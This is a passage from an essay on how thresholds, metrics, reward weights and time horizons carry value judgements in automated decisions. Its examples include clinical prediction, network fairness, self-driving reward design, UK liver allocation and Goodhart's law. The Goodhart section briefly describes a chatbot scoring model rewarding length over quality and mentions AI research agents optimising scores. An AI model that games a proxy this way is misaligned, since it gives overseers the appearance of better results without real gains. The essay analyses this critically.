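Here n is the number of patients, t is the threshold, and the last fraction is the exchange rate between the errors. At a threshold of 1/11, this rate is 0.1, so ten false alarms cancel out one case found. For system B, the result is 45/1,000 − 155/1,000 × 0.1, or 0.0295, which is equivalent to finding 29.5 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms.

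Someone who disagrees with the hospital can use a different rate. System B finds 25 more cases than A but produces 145 more false alarms, or 5.8 for each extra case. Only someone who would accept more than 5.8 false alarms to find one more case should prefer B. Researchers often calculate net benefit over a range of plausible thresholds and compare it with that of treating everyone and treating no one, a method called decision curve analysis.

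Flores and colleagues note that the standard version of net benefit treats the net value of a correct positive result as the same for every patient. Men with prostate cancer, for example, may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. Any mistake in the prediction target, such as using medical bills to stand for health need, also carries over into net benefit.

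### Costs hidden in the area under the curve

Developers often have to compare models before anyone has decided how serious each type of error is. Many then use the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of sick patients flagged against the share of healthy patients flagged as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC looks neutral because nobody has to choose a threshold or weigh one type of error against the other to calculate it.

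Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argued that the AUC contains a judgement about costs anyway, and a different one for each model. Suppose a researcher does not know the right cost ratio but has a view of which ratios are likely. For each ratio, the researcher can find the model's best threshold and work out the cost of its errors there. Averaging these costs, with more weight on the likelier ratios, gives an overall measure of the model. Hand showed that if the weights come from the distribution of the model's own scores, the result depends only on the AUC and the prevalence π:

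average minimum cost = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC)

If a calibrated model gives most patients scores near 0.1, its AUC mostly reflects thresholds near 0.1, which are appropriate when a miss is about nine times as bad as a false alarm. For a model with more spread-out scores, AUC weights the possible cost ratios differently, even though the relative harm of a missed cancer and a false alarm does not depend on the model. Hand likens comparing models by AUC to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

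In one of Hand's artificial examples, two models both have an AUC of 0.75. The weights AUC implies give a probability of about 0.7 that the two errors are equally serious for the first model, and zero for the second. Hand also compared two models of good and bad bank customers. The one that used mortgage and spending data had the higher AUC, at 0.591 against 0.567, but scored lower on Hand's alternative, the H measure, which uses the same weights for every model. Both models were only slightly better than guessing and the gaps between them were small, so this example shows that the ranking can change but gives little evidence of how often it does.

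The H measure still needs somebody to choose the weights. Hand's default was a symmetrical curve centred on equal costs, a choice he admitted was arbitrary. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) replaced it with an asymmetric default for cases where one class is much rarer than the other, while acknowledging that no choice could be fully objective across all problems. The advantage of the H measure is that it judges every model under the same value assumption, which readers can see.

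Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that Hand's result depends on assuming that users always pick the best threshold. Many users do not know how to find it, and the best threshold on test data may not be the best on new patients. They instead considered a user who takes a randomly chosen patient's score as the threshold. If the relative weight of the two error rates is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the expected cost is (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4 for every model, so the AUC has a consistent meaning.

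This answers the charge of incoherence, but it assumes an odd user who picks thresholds at random. Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4, because so many of those thresholds are bad. A hospital looking for a rare disease would not be as likely to flag nine patients in ten as one in ten. Averaged over all those weights, the two error rates also count equally, which is again a judgement about harm.

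Van Calster and colleagues defend the AUC on other grounds. They say it measures how well a model separates sick patients from healthy ones, and nobody should expect it to reflect the consequences of errors. They accept that no AUC, however high, shows that a model is useful. If someone divided every ADNEX probability by 100, the AUC would stay at 0.91, but the predictions would now be too low to recommend advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would not detect this failure. A later section explains how the AUC can even rise while outcomes get worse.

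Much of this dispute depends on how an organisation will use the scores. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) matched common measures to different ways of choosing a threshold. Flores and colleagues consider the AUC suitable when patients compete for a limited but still unknown number of places, such as intensive-care beds. When the system decides each case separately, they recommend measures based on the costs of errors.

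### Loss functions in training

Developers usually train a model to minimise a loss function that is easier to optimise than accuracy, such as squared error or log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. These losses also contain judgements about cost. Flores and colleagues, drawing on work dating from the 1960s, explain that the average squared error of a set of probabilities, known as the Brier score, averages the cost of decisions over every possible cost ratio with equal weight. Log loss puts more weight on extreme ratios. By their formula, a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much in log loss as a threshold of 0.5.

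Few organisations care about every possible threshold. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, and recommended risk thresholds for doing so range from 1.66 to 3 per cent. Flores and colleagues compared four risk models, one of them tuned to a threshold of 2 per cent. Over the full range of thresholds, the tuned model had the worst Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, where lower is better. When they counted only thresholds within the recommended range, it was the best of the four. A developer who chose by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the model that suited the decision. This is a single dataset, but it shows why the range of thresholds matters, and clinicians rather than software have to supply that range.

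Engineers can also account for the greater harm of a missed illness during training, for example by counting each sick patient ten times in the loss. The model's scores are then too high to be real probabilities. A patient whose true chance of illness is 1 in 11 scores 0.5, so the default threshold of 0.5 already treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. If a colleague lowers the threshold on these scores to 0.09 for the same reason, the system will act on anyone with a chance of illness above about 1 per cent, as if a miss were 100 times as bad.

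### Which measures researchers report

Flores and colleagues had a language model read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences to find out which measures are common. Among papers with a yes-or-no classifier, 55.8 per cent reported accuracy at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and 61.3 per cent did at FAccT, which is devoted to fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8 per cent reported the AUC and 33.6 per cent reported accuracy. Brier scores and log loss were rare at all three. A stronger language model broadly confirmed the pattern, but people checked only a handful of papers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the ordering.

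Medical reviews from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that studies report the AUC or a similar measure of ranking, but rarely a decision curve. *Mortality Risk Prediction Models for People With Kidney Failure* found a ranking measure in 41 of 50 studies and a decision curve in only one. *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes*, which covers mothers and children after diabetes in pregnancy, counted 108 of 115 models with an AUC and 10 with a decision curve. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes*, from September 2026, found a decision curve in 3 of 26 studies. Kidney cancer is an exception. *Are We Accurately Predicting Mortality in Renal Cancer?* found that 42.5 per cent of studies used decision curve analysis, so the method is evidently not too difficult for ordinary research teams.

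The threshold formula depends on calibration, which also often goes unchecked. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, an October 2026 review of models that predict sepsis after abdominal surgery, found an explicit calibration analysis in 9 of 45 studies. A better AUC also may not lead to much better decisions. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* reports that decision curves are still rare in heart surgery, and that a comparison in a large national database found only a modest net benefit from machine learning over the established risk score.

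These reviews cover published research, and a hospital that adopts a model may consider the consequences of errors more carefully than its developers did. But it will often have to start from a paper with no guidance on choosing the threshold.

### The argument from inductive risk

In 1953 the philosopher of science Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought it reasonable to demand more confidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The threshold formula expresses Rudner's point numerically.

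Richard Jeffrey answered in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. This is practical because one finding can inform many decisions. A batch of polio vaccine that is probably safe might be good enough for animals but not for children, so no single threshold suits both.

Rudner had already objected to this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that 0.9 is the right figure. Heather Douglas gave a more concrete answer in 2000, using research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Somebody has to classify the borderline slides before anyone can calculate a probability, and how strictly they do so has foreseeable effects on public health and industry.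 The probability a regulator receives therefore already depends on judgements about which errors to risk.

Recent work extends the debate to machine learning. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) applies the argument to algorithmic inference, though only "with a stretch of the imagination", and connects it to decisions about whether an explanation of an algorithm's training data is sufficient. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies it to the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how children's lives would turn out, in which even the best models did poorly. Governments may pass up useful tools if researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are unpredictable, or waste money and harm the people they meant to help if researchers wrongly conclude that they are predictable. So even a benchmark result that triggers no immediate decision carries inductive risk.

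*Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) discusses a related view, that moral stakes can affect what an AI system ought to believe. The stakes could change the probability itself or only the amount of evidence needed for a firm belief, and the paper leans towards the second. Engineers have a practical reason to agree, because keeping the probability separate from the threshold makes them less likely to count the stakes twice and lets others reuse the same scores when the stakes differ.

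### Jeffrey's answer when no one is watching

Jeffrey's division of labour needs a second person who receives the probability and decides. A doctor who reads "12 per cent" can weigh it against what the patient wants. In the benefits office, the software itself compares the score with a stored threshold and stops the payment if the score is higher. The system cannot run without a threshold, even if the data scientist says that the model only estimates the probability of fraud. If nobody chooses one, the software uses the default of 0.5, and families whose scores exceed it lose their income.

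Jeffrey's defender can fairly reply that the second person can act in advance. The data scientist can hand over calibrated probabilities, and a senior official can set the threshold before the system goes live and sign a record of the reasons. This is much better than a forgotten default, and it leaves the value judgement to someone with the authority to make it. But it loses something that Jeffrey's answer offered, because one threshold now covers every claimant, even though a stopped payment that only inconveniences one family can get another evicted. The costs of the errors can also change after the official has left the post. In Hand's example of bank loans, the relative costs of the two errors are likely to depend on future economic conditions.

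Douglas's objection is also stronger here. Before the official sees any probability, somebody has decided which past cases count as fraud, including borderline ones where a claimant may have misread a form. A doctor might notice that a score looks wrong for the patient in the room, but nobody in the benefits office sees the claimant. Jeffrey's answer therefore only partly works for an unattended system. An organisation can separate the threshold from the model, but it cannot leave the judgement until the moment of decision or keep value judgements out of the probability.

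If nobody recorded the reason for a threshold, an outsider may still be able to work out how much weight it gives to missed cases relative to false alarms. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) proposes estimating this from the system's behaviour, by comparing how fast correct detections and false alarms change near the threshold. In the benefits office, suppose four in five claimants who score right at the threshold are honest. The office is then acting as if a missed fraud were four times as bad as a wrongly stopped payment, and it can ask whether anyone agrees with that weighting.

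Bontempi tested the method on 20 simulated systems with known cost ratios and approximately recovered those ratios. The method assumes that the threshold is the best one for somebody's costs. If the threshold is only a default, the result describes how the system treats people, not what anybody intended. The method also needs cases with known correct answers on both sides of the threshold, which an office that investigates only the payments it stops will not have.

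## Choosing whose interests count: weights, limits and time horizons

Setting a threshold means weighing one kind of error against another. The designers of many automated decision systems also have to weigh people's interests against each other, because a donated liver or data-link capacity given to one person is unavailable to others. An optimiser ranks decisions by a single number, so its designers have to combine everyone's interests into that number.

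### Three data flows and two links

Data networks, where software divides the capacity with no user to review the result, show the problem in a simple form.

Suppose a network has two links in a row, each able to carry 1 unit of data per second. A long flow crosses both links, and two short flows use one link each. If the long flow gets x, each short flow can have 1 − x. The software assigns a utility to each flow's rate and looks for the division with the highest total. A common choice is the alpha-fair utility:

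U(x) = x^(1−α) / (1−α), or log x when α = 1

The number α sets how much extra weight goes to flows with low rates. A small increase for a flow with rate x adds to the total in proportion to x^(−α). If one flow has half the rate of another, the same increase counts 2^α times as much for the slower flow, which is twice as much at α = 1 and four times as much at α = 2. At α = 0, the increase counts the same whichever flow gets it.

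In the example, the software maximises U(x) + 2U(1 − x). At α = 0 this is x + 2(1 − x), or 2 − x, which is largest when the long flow gets nothing. For any higher α, the best division is the one where a small increase for the long flow adds exactly as much as it takes from the two short ones:

x^(−α) = 2(1 − x)^(−α), so x = 1 / (1 + 2^(1/α))

| α | Long flow | Each short flow | Total data carried |
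|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| Very large | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

At α = 0 the network carries the most data, because each unit on the long route displaces two units on the short ones. An operator who measured only total traffic would think this an excellent result, although one of the three flows has stopped. Giving all three flows equal shares reduces total traffic by a quarter. Whether that reduction is acceptable depends on what the flows carry. A company moving its own backups overnight might happily choose α = 0, but a public network could hardly do so.

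The mathematician Frank Kelly introduced the case α = 1 in *Charging and rate control for elastic traffic* (1997) and called it proportional fairness. Switching from this division to any other never produces percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. For example, switching to equal shares would give the long flow 50 per cent more and take 25 per cent from each short flow. *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control* (Mo and Walrand, 2000) set out the whole family of rules. As α grows, the result approaches max-min fairness, which raises the lowest rate as far as possible before raising any other.

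The internet has no central controller that solves this problem. Under the classic version of TCP, which controls how fast computers send data, each sender speeds up gradually and halves its rate when a packet goes missing. Kelly and later researchers showed that senders following such rules in effect jointly maximise a total utility. For classic TCP, that total is roughly the sum of −1/(T²x), where T is the round-trip time, the time it takes to send a packet and receive its acknowledgement. This is the alpha-fair formula with α = 2 and more weight for connections with short round trips. If the long flow's round-trip time is twice that of the others, its share in the example falls from 0.41 to 0.26. Engineers designed the procedure in the 1980s to keep heavy traffic from stalling the network, and the low weight on distant connections was a by-product. CUBIC, the default in most operating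 systems today, uses a rule that depends less on round-trip time.

These formulas also divide capacity among flows rather than people. A program that opens ten connections can get about ten shares of a busy link, so an engineer who has chosen α still has to decide who counts as a single user.

### Working backwards from a set of weights

Weights also contain judgements that somebody can recover afterwards, much as a threshold does. Suppose the software of a self-driving car earns 10 points for a safe trip, loses 100 for a crash and gets 0 for staying parked. If p is the probability of a crash, driving scores at least as well as parking when

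10(1 − p) − 100p ≥ 0, or p ≤ 1/11

The formula therefore allows a crash on up to one trip in eleven. Whoever set the penalty at 100 points may have thought it severe. If trips are 10 kilometres long and the designers would tolerate no more than one crash in 500,000 kilometres, the penalty has to be about 500,000 points.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of test to published research. They reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars that use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They studied ten closely, mostly by writing to the authors for details. They also proposed eight checks for a reward formula. Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the formula, while failing any of the others is a warning.

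| Check | Example of a failure | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for behaviour instead of outcomes | Points for keeping to the middle of the lane | 13 of 19 |
| Rankings that nearly everyone would reject | A crash scores higher than staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| Too much tolerance of risk | Driving scores higher than parking despite frequent crashes | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Driving in circles to collect points for progress | No blatant case, one subtle one |
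| Missing outcomes | No term for passengers' comfort | Not counted |
| Outcomes counted twice | Separate terms for collisions and repair bills | Not counted |
| Weights tuned by trial and error | Changing the weights until the software drives acceptably | 8 of the 8 whose authors described the process |
| Incomplete description | A paper that omits the length of a time step | 9 of 10 |

For the second and third checks, Knox and colleagues compared a car that reaches its destination, one that stays parked and one that crashes halfway. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail for the calculation, and in seven of those the crash scored higher than staying parked. This can happen when the software gets points for progress along the road and the points for half a trip exceed the penalty for crashing.

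They then calculated how many kilometres a car would have to drive per crash, under each formula, to score better than a parked car. For comparison, they took the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17, who crash more often per kilometre than any other age group, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for a drunk teenager. Even under the strictest of the nine formulas, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still score better than a parked car.

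One of the nine came from a paper about a racing video game and shouldn't be judged by road standards. The calculation also shows only what a formula would allow, not how often the trained software crashed. But it can be done by hand in a few minutes, without a car, and it would have shown the designers of seven formulas that they had ranked a collision above staying parked.

Researchers set small crash penalties because software that loses 500,000 points for each collision early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that this confuses defining the task with training the software. The penalty can start small and rise to its proper level as the driving improves, but the formula that defines good driving should not depend on how well the current software drives. They also explore stating every term in money, so that the weights share a unit. That would make the trade-offs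 easier to dispute, though a figure based on what people will pay gives more weight to a rich passenger's minute than to a poor one's.

Later work suggests that the problem persisted after their criticism. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the context of Autonomous Driving* (2024), Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner still found weaknesses in how researchers combine safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules into one number, as well as formulas that ignored the driving context.

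The right weights may also differ between places and people. Knox and colleagues note that driving cultures vary by region, and that passengers, pedestrians, nearby residents, manufacturers and regulators all have a stake in how a car drives. They found no research that measures how well a formula matches the interests of such a group. Public procedures for setting weights, which a later section covers, are one attempt to fill that gap.

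### The same value as a limit or as a goal

Designers who do not want to put a price on something can make it a constraint instead. A city might require a developer to include a minimum number of cheap flats without regulating the rest of the plan. Laufer and colleagues point out that a constraint gives no reason to choose between two plans that both satisfy it. If the constraint affects the decision, the best plan usually lies right at the limit.

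Suppose a building will have 100 flats. Each market-price flat makes a profit of $60,000, and each cheap one loses $40,000. If the developer maximises profit and the city requires at least 20 cheap flats, the building will have exactly 20 and make $4 million. If a housing association instead maximises the number of cheap flats and must avoid a loss, it will build 60. Both plans take account of cheap housing and profit, but each provides only the required minimum of the one treated as a limit and as much as possible of the one treated as the goal.

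Laufer and colleagues describe the same choice in public transport. A city can hire private companies that maximise profit and promise a certain level of service to poor neighbourhoods, or it can run an agency that maximises access within a budget. A similar question arose in a project to plan shared refrigerated storage and transport for small farms in rural Wisconsin, many of them run by members of minority groups. Santa González, Piansky and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Fairness*, warn that minimising cost alone could exclude the smallest farms, which are the most expensive to serve. They suggest treating cost as a constraint and adding social equity and environmental sustainability to the objective, alongside economic efficiency.

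A value can be important without belonging in the objective. Laufer and colleagues give the example of car makers who advertise safety as their highest goal. A car designed only for safety would never be driven, so in practice safety works more like a limit on other goals.

Limits can also protect people more reliably than weights. Suppose the city in the housing example replaced the minimum with a bonus paid to the developer for each cheap flat. Replacing a market flat with a cheap one costs the developer $100,000 in profit, so a bonus of $99,000 would produce no cheap flats and one of $101,000 would produce a hundred. A small error in the weight could leave tenants with no cheap flats, whereas the minimum guarantees them 20 whatever the exact costs.

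But a constraint still implies a price. At the minimum of 20, each further cheap flat would cost the developer $100,000, which economists call the shadow price of the constraint. A city that sets the minimum at 20 has in effect decided that the twenty-first flat isn't worth that much, even if no official calculated it.

### Time horizons and the UK liver score

Every formula also leaves out events after some point or gives later events less weight. In reinforcement learning, engineers usually multiply a future reward by a fixed factor for each step of delay. If the factor is 0.99 and the software takes ten steps a second, a crash penalty of 100 that is 30 seconds away counts as about 5 now. Knox and colleagues found this discounting in nearly all the driving papers. It helps the software learn, but they follow the usual view that a task with a clear end, such as a car trip, should be defined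 without it.

In the UK, a five-year horizon helps determine who receives a liver. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that hospitals used to receive livers by geographic zone and then choose among their own patients by need. In 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, introduced a national scheme for livers from donors who die after a brain injury. For each liver, software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for adults across the country and offers the organ to the person with the highest score. Doctors can refuse an organ that looks unsuitable for their patient, but they do not choose who is offered it first.

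The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that the health service considered. Ranking by need puts the sickest first and keeps deaths on the waiting list low, but the sickest may not live long after surgery. Ranking by utility gives the liver to whoever will live longest with it, and leaves the sickest to wait. Ranking by benefit, which the health service chose, gives the liver to the person who gains the most extra days of life. Ranking by benefit resembles α = 0 in the network example, since a day of life counts the same whoever gains it, while ranking by need is closer to a very large α.

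To estimate the benefit, the software predicts survival over the next five years with and without the transplant and takes the difference. Years after the fifth do not count. The table shows how this can affect two invented patients. The older patient would live 0.7 years without a transplant and 8 years with one, and the younger would live 2.4 years without and 25 with.

| Horizon | Years gained by the older patient | Years gained by the younger patient |
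|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 10 years | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| Lifetime | 7.3 | 22.6 |

Changing only the horizon, from five years to ten, moves the older patient from well ahead of the younger one to slightly behind.

The waiting list's entry rules strengthen the effect. Doctors add patients to the list only if they expect them to live at least five years after a transplant, according to the British Liver Trust. Most patients on the list should therefore survive to the horizon, so predicted survival after surgery can do little to distinguish them. The ranking then depends mostly on the software's prediction of how soon each person would die without a transplant.

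Predictions for real patients show this pattern. In a study published in 2024, researchers applied the score to people assessed at the transplant unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, with some synthetic data added. The median predicted survival after a transplant was 1,599 days for patients aged 60 or over and 1,573 days for those aged 25 to 49, out of a maximum of about 1,826. Without a transplant, the medians were 263 and 861 days. The median benefit score was 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger.

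On three other measures of liver disease severity, the two age groups were about equally ill, so the large gap in predicted survival without a transplant may be partly an error. The researchers suggested that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data could have distorted the predictions. Better data could settle whether they did, but not the moral question of whether a year of life that begins after the fifth anniversary should count.

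Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer while their disease was still milder than the normal minimum for a transplant, whereas many younger patients had to become severely ill first. The researchers found no such priority by age in the American scheme or in the one shared by several European countries.

There is still a good case for the scheme, and its five-year horizon is defensible, though not neutral. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* states two aims: more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. After the change, short-term deaths on the list fell and death rates evened out across age groups. A short horizon also avoids predictions that doctors cannot make reliably. Counting whole lifetimes would help younger patients, but it would push many people in their sixties down the list because of their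 age, which they could reasonably call discrimination.

PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), a statement from several charities, reports that monitoring revealed an unintended effect on people with liver cancer and led to an adjustment. A benefit score can be inaccurate for these patients because their livers may still work well. The software may then predict long survival without a transplant and little benefit from one, even though the tumour could grow until surgery is no longer possible.

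Other patients lose out because the score leaves out quality of life. Primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC) is a bile duct disease that doctors typically diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties, and only a transplant can save those who become seriously ill with it. In *NLOS*, the charity PSC Support's response to a review of the scheme, patients describe their time on the list as "years lost" and "just existing". By the score's measure, someone who is exhausted for years but not close to death gains few days of life from a transplant. Some of these patients have received livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. The national scheme does not cover those livers, so doctors at each hospital can choose who gets them and make up for a low score. PSC Support wants to keep that arrangement until a revised scheme has proved fair.

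The scheme has had more scrutiny than most automated systems. A group of liver doctors has monitored it since it began, and NHS Blood and Transplant still reports on its results, most recently after 90 months and 6,623 transplants of all kinds. It updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, and in May 2023 it set the term for being a hospital inpatient to zero. But PSC Support says that other changes the health service had already agreed had not taken effect after more than five years. It wants any redesign to have enough resources, including suitable computer systems, to make agreed changes quickly.

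In March 2025 the health service asked patients for their views as part of a formal review. According to PSC Support, the draft report in September recommended:

- a score based on need, with quality of life and more clinical factors added to the usual measure of disease severity
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
- standard extra points for patients with certain diagnoses whom the main score serves badly
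- a tool that lets people calculate a score, and a way to appeal against it

The first of these would change the scheme's goal as well as its arithmetic. The difficulty would then be deciding how many points a year of exhaustion is worth against a risk of death. The review itself notes a shortage of validated ways to measure quality of life in these patients, and PSC Support agrees.

The review is now complete. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* at the end of 2025 that the work would move into implementation under Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford. NHS Blood and Transplant statisticians have been examining what effects the recommendations would have. The allocation policy that NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) brought into effect on 3 October 2025 kept the national scheme in place.

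### Whose lost electricity counts

Power lines sometimes start wildfires, which are rare but often very destructive. On dry, windy days, electricity companies may switch lines off to prevent this, which cuts power to the customers on those lines. Santa González and colleagues describe an optimisation model that chooses which lines to switch off and which to bury underground, where they can no longer start a fire. An obvious objective is to minimise lost load, the electricity that customers wanted but did not get.

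Suppose two lines carry the same fire risk and the company has to switch one off for a day. One serves a city district of 500 large, air-conditioned homes, which would lose 30 megawatt-hours, or 5 per cent of the city's demand. The other serves a valley with 900 smaller homes, which would lose 20 megawatt-hours, or 80 per cent of the valley's demand.

| What the model minimises | Line it switches off |
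|---|---|
| Total electricity lost | The valley's |
| Number of homes without power | The city district's |
| Largest share of demand that any community loses | The city district's |

Total lost load weights each household by its consumption, though it sounds impartial. A home with a heated pool counts for more than a small flat, and a megawatt-hour that runs a pool pump counts the same as one that runs a patient's oxygen machine. Santa González and colleagues argue more generally that minimising the total can neglect the needs of marginalised communities, whom power cuts tend to hit harder. Their model also considers losses in proportion to each group, so that small communities do not bear an outsized share.

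The modeller still has to decide what a public commitment to fairness means in numbers. The Biden administration's Justice40 initiative aimed to direct 40 per cent of the benefits of certain federal investments to disadvantaged communities. Santa González and colleagues modelled several interpretations of this target, including a share of the budget and a share of the reduction in lost load. If power lines in poor rural areas are long and expensive to bury, a company could spend 40 per cent of its budget there but achieve far less than 40 per cent of the total reduction in lost load.

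The choice of map also matters, because the model relied on official data that label whole census tracts as disadvantaged or not. Tract averages hide poor neighbourhoods inside prosperous tracts, and a national standard may fit badly in a state as varied as Texas, so Santa González and colleagues recommend redefining some of the measures against regional averages.

Even with a carefully chosen objective, several plans can tie for the best value. Optimisation software typically returns one of them without reporting the others, though they may treat people very differently. This is a particular problem when decisions recur. If the company solves each windy day as a separate problem, the valley may lose its power every time, even though each shutoff is optimal by itself. Sharing the burden over a season requires the model to track who has already lost power, and somebody has to decide how long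 a past outage should count.

### Side effects with a weight of zero

An outcome that the formula omits has a weight of zero, so an optimiser will allow any amount of an uncounted harm for the smallest gain in something the formula counts. If a navigation app minimises only its drivers' travel time, it will send a thousand cars a day past a primary school to save each driver one second.

Economists call effects on outsiders externalities and have methods for estimating their size. In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) combine these methods with systems thinking, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. They want designers to work out who was affected and how, and when to include those people in the optimisation. They trace unintended harm to ignorance, error and a preference for short-term goals. Difficulty of measurement seems to be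 another cause, since in the case of the liver score, doctors knew that waiting patients suffered but the survival formula had no term for suffering.

Because designers cannot list every side effect in advance, Dario Amodei and others proposed in 2016 that software be penalised for its overall impact on its surroundings. Designers would still have to define impact and choose a weight for it. The penalty would also apply to good changes, so with a high enough weight, a self-driving car would do best by staying parked. Knox and colleagues warn that the proposal shares some of the dangers of rewarding behaviour instead of outcomes.

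## How a metric can improve while the goal is missed

Even a metric that everyone has agreed on can rise while the goal it stands for stalls or falls. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in the context of monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

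Many metrics stay useful after they become targets. Whether optimising a metric helps or harms depends on the kind of errors it has, which outcomes people record, and whether the system's decisions change those outcomes.

### Selecting errors along with quality

Suppose an employer uses software to score job applicants and wants to hire those who will perform best. Both the score and later performance are standardised, so the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. They are also jointly normal, which means roughly that each follows a bell curve and a straight line describes how they are related. If their correlation is ρ, an applicant who scores k standard deviations above average can be expected to perform as follows:

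expected performance = ρ × k

If the correlation between applicants' scores and their ability is 0.7, those who score 3 standard deviations above the mean are, on average, only 2.1 standard deviations above the mean in ability. The gap of 0.9 is due to luck. Only about one applicant in 740 scores at least that high, and most of them do so through a mixture of ability and luck, so an employer who picks the highest score selects for both.

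Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this the regressional variant and point out that no imperfect metric can avoid it. Raising the bar from k = 2 to k = 3 still increases expected performance from 1.4 to 2.1, so the top scorer remains the best choice, and the employer's only mistake is to expect a performance of 3. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because anyone who knows the correlation can discount the score in advance.

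### Why the goal sometimes falls

The result changes if the errors are usually small but occasionally huge. Suppose 10,000 people apply and the score measures performance exactly, except that a software fault adds 10 points to one record in a hundred. The correlation between score and performance is again about 0.7.

| Applicants hired | Average performance with normal errors | Average performance with rare, large errors |
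|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 0 |

A moderately selective employer does better with the faulty records than with normal errors, but a very selective one hires only people with faulty records, who are no better than average. A correlation measured across all applicants is therefore a poor guide to how good the highest-scoring applicants are.

A mathematical analysis by El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggests that selecting too small a share of candidates by a metric can be counterproductive when its errors follow a power law, which makes huge errors far more common than a bell curve does. The threshold is a share of √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the metric and the goal. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed instead,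 their formula implies that a metric with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative until the selected share falls to about one candidate in 50 billion.

These figures assume that the errors are unrelated to the goal. The outcome can be worse if the largest errors tend to occur in the worst cases. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct such an example, where the goal falls towards its minimum as the metric rises. In one version, doubling the cut-off on the metric eventually divides the expected goal by four.

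Manheim and Garrabrant describe three more ways in which optimisation can break the link between a metric and its goal.

- **Extremal.** The relationship may hold only in the range that somebody has observed. Suppose that m reminder calls a month do a patient m − m²/10 units of good. A clinic whose records cover nought to two calls will see a nearly straight line, worth about 0.8 units per call. If its software extrapolates and makes ten calls, the clinic will expect 8 units of benefit and get none.
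- **Causal.** Changing the metric may not change the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' marks raises the marks without teaching anybody anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a chatbot's answers. If informative answers also tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting by its score then yields longer answers that are no better.
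- **Adversarial.** Other people may respond to the metric for their own ends. British officials in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, so some people bred cobras to kill, and there were more snakes than before.

In the causal case, the goal may simply fail to improve, and the organisation loses what it spent on raising the metric. *Embedded Agency* notes that the extremal case is harder to anticipate than ordinary selection error, because behaviour can change sharply once a system optimises harder than anyone has before.

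### Research agents and the size of a codebook

AI agents now run long series of experiments to improve other software, using a score to decide which changes to keep. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of such work at Amazon, where agents ran more than 220 experiments on two book recommendation systems.

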